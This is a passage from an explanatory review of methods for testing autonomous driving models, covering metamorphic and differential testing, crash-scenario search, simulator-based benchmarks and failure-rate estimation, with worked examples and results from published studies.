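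Neither Georgia Tech nor Oygenblik and colleagues report a planted trigger in a production vehicle. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because an owner would have no reason to look for a working trigger.

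## Comparing runs that should match

A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but much unsafe driving doesn't end in one. A car that passes a cyclist too closely, for example, usually doesn't hit them. To catch such mistakes, a tester needs to know what the car should have done, but most scenes allow many acceptable actions. When a parked van blocks half the lane, a careful driver could wait for oncoming traffic to clear or go around the van slowly straight away, and could leave more or less room when passing.

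A test oracle is a rule for deciding whether observed behaviour counts as a failure. Nobody has a complete one for driving, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. Counting only collisions misses close passes, and measuring distance from a recorded human path treats safe alternatives as errors. Testers can partly avoid the problem by comparing runs, because it is often easier to specify how two runs should relate than to specify the correct behaviour in either one.

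### Changing a scene in a known way

Metamorphic testing compares a system's behaviour before and after a known change to its input. For a driving model, it takes five steps:

1. Run the model in an ordinary scene, the source scene, and record a measurement such as its average speed.
2. Make one known change to the scene and keep everything else the same.
3. State how the measurement should change, or that it should stay the same. This statement is the metamorphic relation.
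4. Choose a tolerance for ordinary variation between runs.
5. Run the model in the changed scene. If the result breaks the relation by more than the tolerance, the test fails.

Suppose a car averages 12.0 metres per second on a dry road. The tester adds rain, which lengthens braking distances and makes it harder to see, so the car should not go faster:

speed in rain ≤ speed on the dry road + *δ*

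With a tolerance *δ* of 0.5 metres per second, the car passes if it averages 12.3 in the rain and fails if it averages 13.1. The tester doesn't need to know the right speed for that road in the rain.

The tolerance determines how many false alarms the test raises. If the average speed varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28. Assuming a normal distribution, a car whose speed is unaffected by rain would exceed the 0.5 tolerance by chance in about 4 percent of tests. A tolerance of 0.85 would cut this to about one test in 750, but the test would usually miss a real increase of 0.6.

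A pass is weak evidence of safety, because a car that drives at 12 metres per second in both runs passes even if that speed is too fast for the road in any weather. A stricter relation could require the car to slow down by at least 1 metre per second in the rain, but this would fail a car that was already driving slowly enough for rain.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, distinguish changes that should leave a path alone from changes that should alter it. They tested robot arms, not cars, but their relations are easy to adapt. A slightly brighter scene should leave the path alone. If the tester moves the target object, the path should move too, by an amount between two limits:

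*α* × distance moved ≤ change in path ≤ *β* × distance moved

The lower limit catches a model that ignores the change, and the upper limit one that overreacts. For a car passing a parked van, a tester might set *α* to 0.5 and *β* to 2. If the van stands 40 centimetres further into the lane, the car's path beside it should shift by 20 to 80 centimetres.

Valle and colleagues compared 9,320 pairs of runs from five models. They concluded that testers need such comparisons as well as a check on whether the robot completed its task, because that check doesn't measure how well the robot moved. The matched routes in Fail2Drive and the edits to the reasoning of vision-language-action models also work by changing one thing at a time.

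### Deriving relations from traffic rules

Experts usually write metamorphic relations by hand, and each relation applies only to some scenes. A rule about school zones, for example, is useless on a motorway recording. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the relations and match them to scenes.

AutoMT starts from official traffic rules, 38 from Germany and 72 from California. Three language models each turn a rule into a relation with three parts: a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. For the rule about stopping at a red light, the car approaches a junction, AutoMT adds a red light, and the car should slow down. GPT-4o, one of the three models, then checks the relations with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the relation agrees with the rule, and AutoMT keeps the best relation.

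AutoMT can apply a relation only to a suitable recording. A vision-language model describes the weather, road and objects in a one-second clip, and AutoMT adds the car's recorded speed and steering. It then selects a relation that fits, giving priority to those it has used least. An image editor adds an object or changes the weather, as the relation specifies, and a video model generates a new clip from the edited image.

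The matching step prevents some absurd tests. For example, one relation requires a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, but a car already driving at 40 km/h doesn't need to. AutoMT is supposed to use that relation only with clips in which the car exceeds the limit.

Three experts reviewed the relations, and over 93 percent of their ratings for each region were "agree" or "strongly agree". But only 40.7 percent of the edited German clips and 47.9 percent of the Californian ones passed automated validity checks, mostly because the requested change did not show up properly in the images. Clips made from nine expert-written relations had similar problems, with 50.4 percent valid for Germany and 38.8 percent for California, so the image editor seems to be the main weakness.

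Liang and colleagues tested six small networks that predict speed and steering from images, including PilotNet. To pass a "slow down" test, a network's predicted speed had to fall below a limit that depended on how much the six networks' predictions varied. Depending on the network and region, 9 to 28 percent of AutoMT's tests found a violation, compared with 5 to 16 percent for the nine expert relations. The higher rate is an advantage only if the violations are real. AutoMT also made 46 kinds of change to the scenes, including dust storms and crashed vehicles, so it covered situations that the experts' list did not.

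To check this, the researchers showed 15 licensed drivers 118 pairs of clips and asked whether the predicted motion was reasonable. The table gives shares of all cases.

| AutoMT's verdict | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| No violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The false-positive rate of 14.8 percent that Liang and colleagues report is a share of all cases. Of the violations AutoMT reported, about a third (14.8 / 44.1) looked reasonable to the drivers. AutoMT also missed 39 percent (19.0 / 48.3) of the cases the drivers considered unreasonable. The drivers' judgement is a rough standard, because agreement among them was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

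In one disagreement, AutoMT added snow and a network kept its speed. This broke the relation, but the drivers thought the speed was safe. In another, a network passed the test by slowing down for an added red light, although the drivers expected it to stop. Requiring the network to slow down was too weak a test for a red light and arguably too strict for light snow.

These results are weak evidence about current end-to-end models. The six networks are small and mostly old designs, and the tests were open-loop, so none of the violations led to a simulated crash. The procedure for deriving relations is more likely to apply to current models. A simulator could add the red light directly, which would avoid most of the problems with edited images.

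### Comparing several systems on the same input

In differential testing, a tester gives several systems the same input and looks for disagreements. If one version of a model steers left and another steers right on the same image, the tester can examine that image without having defined the correct answer in advance. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends the method for systems that developers keep retraining, because it directly shows what an update has improved or made worse.

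Differential testing works best when correct systems should produce identical results, as two calculators should. Two good driving models can steer slightly differently on every image, so most disagreements between them don't indicate a failure. *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs* (Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum, 2025) introduces DiffTest4AV, a tool designed to find the few that do. It uses statistics to separate meaningful differences from ordinary variation, ranks the meaningful ones by severity, and checks whether they persist over a sequence of images.

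The severity and persistence of a disagreement between runs both matter. In a hypothetical example, four versions of a model steer straight ahead and a fifth turns the front wheels one degree to the left. If the car has 2.7 metres between its axles and is travelling at 20 metres per second, this moves it about 1.3 metres sideways within a second, enough to leave many lanes. At 5 metres per second, it moves only 8 centimetres in the same time. Even at the higher speed, the car moves little more than a centimetre in the first tenth of a second, and the model's next output can still correct the error. A single odd output is therefore usually harmless, but it could cause a crash if it persists for a full second.

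Woodlief and colleagues ran five versions of Openpilot on three existing image collections and found failures that were severe, statistically clear and long-lasting. This evidence is unusually relevant because people use Openpilot on real roads and its driving model is end-to-end. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) studied the same model as an example of end-to-end driving in an industrial product. But the tests were open-loop, so they don't prove that a car would have left its lane, and a driver supervising Openpilot might have corrected the error in time. The failures are good candidates for closed-loop tests.

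### Errors that every system shares

Differential testing can't detect an error that all the compared systems make in the same way. Suppose five versions of a model each fail on 2 percent of images. If their failures were independent, all five would fail together on about 3 images in a billion (0.02⁵), and a comparison would find nearly every failure. But versions of one product probably learn from similar data and share much of their design. If half of each version's failures come from a flaw they all share, the five versions fail together on 1 percent of images, and the comparison misses those failures.

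Even quite different models can fail together, as the four strongest models did at Fail2Drive's walls across the road. A tester who only compared their paths might have seen all four cars heading the same way and missed the failure.

The majority can also be wrong. If only the newest version brakes for a wall, it will be the outlier, so a tester has to examine the scene before deciding which version is at fault.

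Metamorphic testing doesn't have this blind spot, because it compares each model with itself. A model that plans the same path with and without a wall fails the test, whatever other models do. Metamorphic testing does miss errors that affect the source scene and the changed scene equally, such as driving too fast in both. The two methods therefore work well together, and *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing* combines them.

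### Failures in easier cases

A tester can also compare versions of one scene that differ only in difficulty. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* does this for merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction. In a merge, the ego vehicle has to give way to a vehicle on the main road, which approaches at the speed limit. A stationary vehicle stands further along the road. The car can wait, or it can merge in front of the approaching vehicle if two conditions hold:

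- time to reach the merge point ≤ distance of the approaching vehicle / speed limit
- braking distance from the speed reached there ≤ distance to the stationary vehicle

Suppose the car starts from rest 20 metres before the merge point and accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared. It arrives after √(2 × 20 / 2.5) = 4 seconds, at 10 metres per second. If the speed limit is 15 metres per second, the approaching vehicle has to start at least 4 × 15 = 60 metres away. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Distances of 60 and 10 metres therefore define the most critical configuration in which the car can still merge first, ignoring vehicle lengths and safety margins.

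Larger distances make the task easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe is still safe and others become possible. A car that merges safely at 60 and 10 metres should also do so at 80 and 20. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls an autopilot "rational" if it always meets this condition, which is a form of metamorphic relation.

The paper tested four modular autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, and those of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) and four end-to-end ones (InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive). All eight had safety failures at the boundary between waiting and going, starting to move when the gap was slightly too small. TransFuser failed this way in 71.5 percent of test cases at junctions with yield signs. The paper suggests that such situations are rare and require very precise judgement of speeds and distances.

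Five of the eight also failed in easier cases after passing harder ones. The table lists every scenario type in which this happened.

| Autopilot | Scenario type | Failures at the boundary | Failures in easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Merge | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| MILE | Junction with traffic lights | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| TransFuser | Merge | 6.8% | 4.2% |
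| LMDrive | Merge | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Apollo (modular) | Lane change | 29.4% | 3.9% |

All four end-to-end autopilots appear in the table, with rates from 1.7 to 7.3 percent, but Apollo is the only modular one that does. This suggests that learned drivers are more prone to failures in easier cases, though eight autopilots are a small sample and Apollo's rate is similar to the others. The end-to-end rates might also be higher if some of these autopilots had not failed completely in other tests. For example, MILE and TransFuser never carried out the lane change, so they could not make mistakes during it.

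Those cars would pass a test that counted only collisions, and so would Apollo, which waited unnecessarily in 12.7 percent of the merge tests. A test oracle has to measure progress as well as safety, because otherwise a car could get the best score by standing still.

### Why testing only the hardest cases is not enough

Testers have good reasons to concentrate on hard cases. Suppose a car and another vehicle drive towards a merge at the same constant speed, and the car never reacts to the other vehicle. They collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time, so their starting distances from it must differ by no more than 10 metres. If a tester chooses both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, the car passes 81 percent of the tests (0.9²) by luck.

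Testing hard cases largely removes this luck. If an autopilot were also rational, a few tests near the boundary would cover all the easier cases. With 20 values for each of the two distances, a tester could pass the car after testing only the combinations along the edge of the safe region instead of all 400.

For an autopilot like LMDrive, that conclusion would be wrong. Boundary tests would find the failures at the boundary but miss the more frequent ones in easier merges. Fixing the boundary failures would then give the tester unjustified confidence in the rest.

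Failures in easier cases can also matter more in traffic, where comfortable gaps are presumably much more common than the smallest possible ones. If 10 of 1,000 merges are close to the boundary, a car that fails half of those and 2 percent of the others would fail 5 times near the boundary and about 20 times elsewhere. The published percentages can't be used directly for such an estimate because they are shares of chosen test cases, not of real merges.

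A tester can also sample the easier cases at random. If 5 percent of them fail, 59 random tests give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). This is practical for one type of merge in a simulator, but repeating it for every road layout, kind of weather and type of vehicle takes a lot of work, which testing only the hardest cases was supposed to avoid.

### Scenes that should be equivalent

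Some changes to a scene should not affect its difficulty. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites earlier tests in which autopilots passed a scene and then failed it after the testers rotated all the vehicles on the map. The distances and speeds were the same, so the same manoeuvres were safe in both scenes. For a model that uses cameras, a tester would also have to rotate the sun and the surroundings, or the lighting and background in the images would change.

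The paper describes a similar test of LMDrive. When one vehicle approached from 35 metres away, the car merged in front of it. When the testers added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres away, the car waited for both to pass. The second vehicle did not reduce the gap in front of the first, so it should not have affected the decision. Waiting was safe, but the result shows that a car that merges successfully in one test won't necessarily make the same decision in an equivalent one.

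A run restarted partway through should also match the original. Suppose a car brakes smoothly from 50 metres before an obstacle. If the tester starts a new run from 30 metres, with the speed and surroundings the car had at that point, the car should brake as it did before. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls this property determinacy. Without it, a successful run is evidence that the car brakes safely from its starting point, but not from the states it passed through afterwards. The comparison needs care if the model uses past images or positions, because restarting without that history changes its input.

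### Telling a model's error from an impossible scene

The equations for a merge show in advance whether a safe manoeuvre exists. Most scenes are too complicated for such equations, so a tester who sees a crash may not know whether any driver could have avoided it. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with AIProbe, which compares the tested system with a search program.

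AIProbe first generates varied tasks by dividing the range of each setting, such as the position of an obstacle, into equal intervals and drawing values from every interval. For each task, the search program tries sequences of actions in the simulator, backing up when one leads to a failure. AIProbe attributes a failure to the tested system if the search program reaches the goal and the system doesn't, and to the task if no safe sequence exists.

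Separating impossible tasks from an agent's own mistakes can completely change how a result looks. One of the five test environments is a grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. The standard agent failed an average of 6,815 out of 10,000 tasks, but all of those tasks were impossible, so it had made no mistakes. Agents with a deliberate defect, such as having no information about lava, also failed about 2,140 of the possible tasks.

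A defective agent can make fewer errors than a sound one. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the standard agent made 263 errors on average, while one that lacked information about the distance to the other aircraft made 120. Mehta and colleagues found that the defective agents flew faster and so avoided some collisions. A tester who compared only error counts would have preferred the defective agent.

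None of the environments involves driving, where AIProbe would face three difficulties. First, the search can take too long. In the game Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, so the cause of any failure on those tasks remained unknown. Second, AIProbe requires a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Mehta and colleagues could not attribute failures in a walking simulation for this reason, and CARLA runs vary too. Third, the search can use hindsight. If the simulated car hits a child who runs out from behind a bus, the search can return to an earlier moment and brake before the child is visible. This would show that the collision was physically avoidable, but not that a driver without that knowledge should have avoided it.

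### False alarms

Impossible scenes are common in driving tests, especially when a program generates them by searching for crashes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects several analyses of who was to blame for the accidents. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents produced by one such program, AV-Fuzzer, and for 10 of 31 produced by another, DriveFuzz. Even with random starting positions from CARLA's leaderboard, the car being tested was not to blame for 25 of 104 accidents. A developer who tried to fix all of these accidents would be training the car on some that it could not have prevented.

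Repeated scenes can also inflate the accident count. Another program, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, but they came from only four distinct situations. The rest were repeats that differed only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's decision.

When real failures are rare, most of the failures a test reports can be false alarms, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a tester runs the rain test on 10,000 pairs, and the model really fails in 100 of them. If the test detects 90 percent of those failures and raises a false alarm in 4 percent of the other pairs, it reports 90 real failures and 396 false ones.

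Running each reported pair again removes most alarms caused by chance. If the runs are independent, about 16 of the 396 false alarms would recur, along with 81 of the 90 real faults. A single rerun can also discard a dangerous fault that appears only occasionally, so a tester should rerun suspicious pairs several times and record the failure rate instead of a pass or fail. Reruns don't help when the relation is wrong. A car that drives safely through light snow at its usual speed will fail AutoMT's test every time, and only someone who examines the scene can recognise the false alarm.

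## Searching for scenarios that cause failure

Comparing runs helps a tester judge a scene, but someone still has to choose the scene. A merge test that varies two distances, with 20 values for each, has only 400 combinations. A scenario with ten such parameters has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, combinations, most of them harmless. Testers can ask experts which situations are dangerous or have a program search for them.

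### Staged collisions

Euro NCAP, the programme that gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, tests collision avoidance by putting a car on course for a crash. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in *NeuroNCAP*, a benchmark first presented in 2024. They used a neural network to reconstruct and render 14 drives from the nuScenes dataset. They removed all moving road users from each scene and put one vehicle back as the target. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it hits the target after about four seconds. The target stands in the car's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the target's position, angle and speed.

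A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score depends on the impact speed *v*ᵢ and the speed *v*ᵣ at which the vehicles would have collided if the car had done nothing:

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − *v*ᵢ / *v*ᵣ)

A car that slows from 10 to 6 metres per second before it hits a stationary vehicle scores 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6.

The table shows how often each driver collided. The "path correction" is a conventional program that moves points on the planned path away from places where the model expects other road users. UniAD normally includes it, and the researchers added it to VAD.

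| Driver | Stationary target | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without path correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with path correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD without path correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with path correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule brakes if UniAD detects an object less than two seconds ahead in a corridor four metres wide. This is enough to avoid most stationary vehicles, so UniAD has usually detected the vehicles its network drives into. At distances of 5 to 15 metres, it detected 97 percent of the stationary targets. Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the planner can't handle situations so unlike its training data. The path correction helps, but because it moves each point on the path separately, it sometimes makes the car steer into the target and speed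 up just before impact.

The head-on results are harder to judge because it is unclear how many of those collisions a good driver could avoid. Braking alone can't prevent them, and no tested driver avoided more than about a quarter. The renderer also distorts very close objects and can't show moving pedestrians or rain, and the target never reacts to the car.

The NeuroNCAP team designed each scenario by hand. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generative models for much of this work. A tester describes an event in a sentence, such as a white car driving straight at the ego vehicle. An image model generates a picture of the car, another model converts the picture into a 3D object, and GPT-4o sets the object's size and path. While the tested model drives, a video model corrects flaws in the rendered images. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, built on 47 nuScenes scenes.

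All four end-to-end models collided in most of these scenarios: DiffusionDrive in 85.0 percent, VAD in 85.3, UniAD in 86.3 and SparseDrive in 87.6. With 300 scenarios, chance alone could produce differences this small. A second measure also takes into account the severity of a collision:

score = 100 / (1 + *k* × *s* × *v*)

Here *k* depends on the kind of object, *s* is its size and *v* is the ego vehicle's speed at impact. VAD scores highest, at 39.4, while DiffusionDrive, which collided least often, scores 27.5. But the formula leaves out the other vehicle's speed, so a car that has stopped in front of an oncoming lorry scores 100 even if the lorry then hits it.

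Training VAD on generated scenes lowered its collision rate in NeuroNCAP's scenarios only from 90 to 85 percent.

### How a search works

Generating scenarios from text saves labour, but a person still has to think of the danger. A search program tries scenarios, measures how dangerous each one was and uses the results to choose the next ones. The emergency-braking test that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use in *SimFusion* is a simple example, in which a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car:

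1. The tester chooses the parameters and their ranges. This test has three: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts to cross.
2. The program draws 20 scenarios spread across these ranges.
3. The simulator runs each scenario, and the program calculates a danger measure from the result.
4. The program selects scenarios, favouring the more dangerous ones, and creates new ones from them. It combines the parameters of two scenarios and changes some of the values slightly, which is called mutation.
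5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used up its time budget, three hours in this test. It then reports every scenario that the test oracle counts as a failure.

The danger measure can be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. For vehicles in the same lane, a common choice is time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If the car drives at 14 metres per second, 12 metres behind a vehicle driving at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 12 / (14 − 8) = 2 seconds. In a second test, where a slower vehicle cuts in, Sorokin and colleagues count a time to collision below 0.5 seconds as a failure.

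The search needs a danger measure as well as an oracle because a pass or fail doesn't show how close a run came to failure. If the car misses the pedestrian by 3 metres in one run and by 1.2 metres in another, both runs pass, but the second is a better starting point for finding a collision. The measure also limits what the search can find. One based on the distance between road users won't guide the search towards an empty junction, where the car might run a red light.

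This method is called evolutionary search, or evolutionary fuzzing when it alters inputs to make software fail. Random sampling, the simplest alternative, ignores earlier results. Most of its runs test harmless scenarios, but because the runs are independent, testers can use them to draw statistical conclusions such as the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make the car fail. It treats a scenario as a sequence of small disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading. At each time step, a program chooses the next disturbance, often using reinforcement learning. Among the sequences that end in a failure, it tries to find the one with the highest value of

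log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*_T)

where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, given what has happened so far. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian who suddenly sprints, which has a probability of one in a million. It also hits a pedestrian who makes three slightly unusual movements, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The second sequence has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so adaptive stress testing prefers it. An evolutionary search that measures only distance has no such preference. Adaptive stress testing depends on a realistic model of these probabilities, and it finds a likely failure, not the total probability of all failures.

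### Searches on modular and rule-based drivers

Much of the published work on scenario search tests modular software. One reason, according to Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, is that industry uses such software more widely than end-to-end models. Their program Causal-Fuzzer tests Baidu's modular driving software, Apollo, by changing the routes and speeds of other vehicles.

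An ordinary fuzzer might spend half its runs moving a vehicle that has no effect on the car. Causal-Fuzzer estimates how much each vehicle affects the car's actions and the chance of a violation, and changes the most influential vehicles more often. For a vehicle that is either present or absent, the effect on collisions is

effect = *P*(collision | vehicle present) − *P*(collision | vehicle absent)

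where the tester sets the vehicle's presence and leaves everything else to follow from it. If the car collides in 30 percent of runs with a vehicle on its left and in 5 percent without one, the effect is 25 percentage points.

Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with 42.4 for the best alternative, and it needed 32.1 scenarios to find the first critical one instead of 71.5. The search speed is the more convincing result, because Tang and colleagues decide which violations are distinct using the same kind of causal graph that guides their search, which puts the other methods at a disadvantage. They also report covering 12.9 causal relationships instead of 6.8, a 90 percent increase, but elsewhere in the paper they give the improvement as 22 percent.

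*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) divides the search among three programs. One uses a language model to propose difficult scenes with fog, rain or darkness. Another uses metamorphic testing to check how the car responds, and the third uses these results to decide which scenes to explore further. The researchers tested a simple rule-based driver in a simulator without camera images, so they represented fog as errors in the positions and speeds the driver received.

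On a motorway, the three programs together found 52 failures per 100 scenarios. The first two found 14 without sharing results, and the first found 12 by itself. At a roundabout, all three found 52, the first two found 58, and the first found 38. Each test had only 50 rounds, so the gap between 52 and 58 could easily be chance. The motorway result suggests that feedback between the programs can help, but the study provides almost no evidence about end-to-end models.

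*SimFusion* is meant to speed up searches by using two simulators. The detailed one has realistic physics and can simulate sensors. The simple one gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users and runs 1.8 to 4 times as fast. Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict when their results would agree on whether the car failed. The search runs a scenario in the simple simulator only if the classifier puts the probability of agreement above 0.8.

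Neither system tested was end-to-end. Autoware Mini is a modular system, and FrenetiX is a motion planner. The table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed per search. The "prediction model" estimates how dangerous a scenario is, and the search skips the simulation when that estimate is clear enough.

| Test | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Prediction model | SimFusion |
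|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, Autoware Mini | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in, Autoware Mini | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, FrenetiX | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs. It is less suitable for showing that a scenario is safe. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator but had not been run in the detailed one. When they ran these in the detailed simulator, 20 percent of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16 percent of the lane changes failed.

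This shortcut does not work directly for end-to-end models, because they plan from sensor data, which the simple simulators do not provide. Every step of every scenario needs new images, so searching takes more computation for end-to-end models than for planners that accept a list of objects.

### Searches on end-to-end models

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by searching first and producing images only for the winning scenario. The program chooses a vehicle from a recorded nuScenes scene and looks for a path that would challenge the ego vehicle. A diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing random noise, proposes a batch of realistic ones, and a simple physics model simulates how the vehicle would follow them. Each path's danger score rises with closeness to the ego vehicle and falls for collisions or leaving the road. The program then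 picks mostly high-scoring paths, adds noise to them, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and repeats the process.

A video model turns the result into images for six cameras. Generating one scene takes about 14 minutes on a server with four graphics processors, and nearly half of that time is spent making the images. The program discards any scene in which the ego vehicle couldn't have followed its recorded path safely, so every remaining scene has at least one safe path.

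The researchers generated 156 scenes and tested four end-to-end models. The table shows how often a planned path led to a collision, averaged over the three seconds of the plan. The original scenes went through the same video model, so image quality can't explain much of the difference.

| Model | Original scenes | Challenger's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% |
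| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% |

In a smaller test with UniAD, removing the danger measure reduced the collision rate from 6.17 to 0.13 percent, which shows that the search itself makes the scenes difficult. The models also share weaknesses. Depending on the pair, 45 to 85 percent of the scenes in which one model collided at least once also caused a collision for the other.

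Challenger's test is open-loop, which Xu and colleagues call a key limitation. A model can't slow down early to prepare for a cut-in, and a planned collision might disappear when the model plans again half a second later. The search also never runs the tested model, so it finds traffic that would be difficult for any driver but can't target a weakness specific to one model, such as a memorised arrangement of cones.

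*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) adds adversarial vehicles to a closed-loop test of UniAD and VAD. Both models scored above 0.8 on two of the test's measures without these vehicles, but did notably worse with them. The attack on Alpamayo in *ReasonBreak* used the tested model's own responses, but only in open loop. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) focuses the search another way, by forecasting where a system will misbehave.

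The most direct way to find hidden failures in an end-to-end model would be a closed-loop search that varies the scene and responds to how the model drives. There is much less published evidence for such searches on end-to-end models than on modular software.

### What a failure count means

A search that rewards danger tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid, as AV-Fuzzer's record of accidents caused by other vehicles shows. A simple calculation can remove some of them. To avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in and keeps its speed, a car has to brake by at least

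required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

If the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the gap is 5 metres, the car has to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. Unless the car can swerve, the crash is unavoidable from that moment. A tester should still check the seconds before that moment, because a careful driver might have noticed the other vehicle drifting over and slowed down.

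A search can also find many failures that are mostly alike. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the emergency-braking failures by features such as speed and smallest distance. The prediction model found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. But its failures covered 11 percent of the groups, compared with 60 percent for the simulator's, so a developer would learn more from the simulator's shorter list. SimFusion covered 94 percent, although its failures were less evenly spread over the groups.

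Some reported failures are artifacts of the simulator. Simple and detailed simulators agreed on only 62 percent of the FrenetiX scenarios and 79 percent of the Autoware Mini scenarios. *SimFusion* describes the simple simulators as mostly missing failures, but its precision and recall figures imply two to three times as many false alarms as misses. Confirming a failure in a second simulator removes some false alarms, but even the detailed simulator, though closer to a real road, is still an approximation.

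The number of failures a search finds also doesn't show how often the car would fail in traffic. In the emergency-braking test, the same software failed in 20 percent of the scenarios when the search used only the detailed simulator and in 60 percent when it used SimFusion. The second rate was higher because that search spent more of its runs on scenarios that made the software fail, not because the software was more dangerous.

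### From one failure to a set of tests

After a search finds a failure, developers try to fix it and rerun the scenario. A pass is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because the retrained model may have learned to handle only that scenario. Developers need new scenarios with the same underlying problem, and *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to generate them.

Cao and colleagues started with DriveFuzz, a fuzzer that ran Autoware, a modular system, 1,000 times in CARLA. In 169 runs, at least one oracle reported a failure. There were 150 red-light violations, 76 lane violations, 23 collisions and 10 cases of the car getting stuck, with some runs in several categories. When Cao and colleagues checked the 169 cases by hand, their labels differed from DriveFuzz's in 13, and they marked 19 as uncertain.

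The labels also give little information about the cause. In one case, the car hit a road user on its route. A language model that received only a summary of the scene and the label "collision" produced a new scenario in which the car ran a red light instead. Running the light is also a failure, but the new scenario doesn't help a developer find out whether the first fault still exists.

Bug2Scenario uses a language model to describe the cause of a failure from the records of the run, for example that someone partly blocks the route and the car doesn't slow down enough. The language model then proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should preserve this cause. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario file. After the simulation, people check whether the original cause is still present.

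The researchers chose 30 failures and had six language models generate one new scenario for each, with and without the description of the cause.

| Result, out of 180 scenarios | With the cause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| An oracle reported a failure | 94 | 87 |
| Same cause, clearly confirmed | 65 | 53 |
| Same cause, including partial or borderline cases | 99 | 80 |

The increase from 80 to 99 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.011), but the increase from 53 to 65 is not (*p* = 0.104). Even the significant result is less certain than it looks, because the test treats the 180 scenarios as independent although they come from only 30 failures. Describing the cause did not help for failures that involved a collision, where it led to 8 clearly confirmed scenarios out of 72, compared with 11 without the description.

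The most useful finding is the gap between 94 and 65, which means that nearly a third of the scenarios that triggered an oracle did not clearly reproduce the original fault, even with the cause described. A developer who assumed that every new failure was the original fault would misjudge whether a repair had worked. The same check should be possible for an end-to-end model, because the description of the cause refers to what happens on the road, not to which module failed. Matched pairs like those in Fail2Drive would make the check stricter, since a tester could remove the supposed cause and see whether the car then passes.

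### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Importance sampling can turn deliberately dangerous tests into an estimate of how often a car would fail. The tester makes rare situations more common than they are in traffic, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate after *N* runs is

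estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the car fails in run *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The function *q* is called the proposal distribution.

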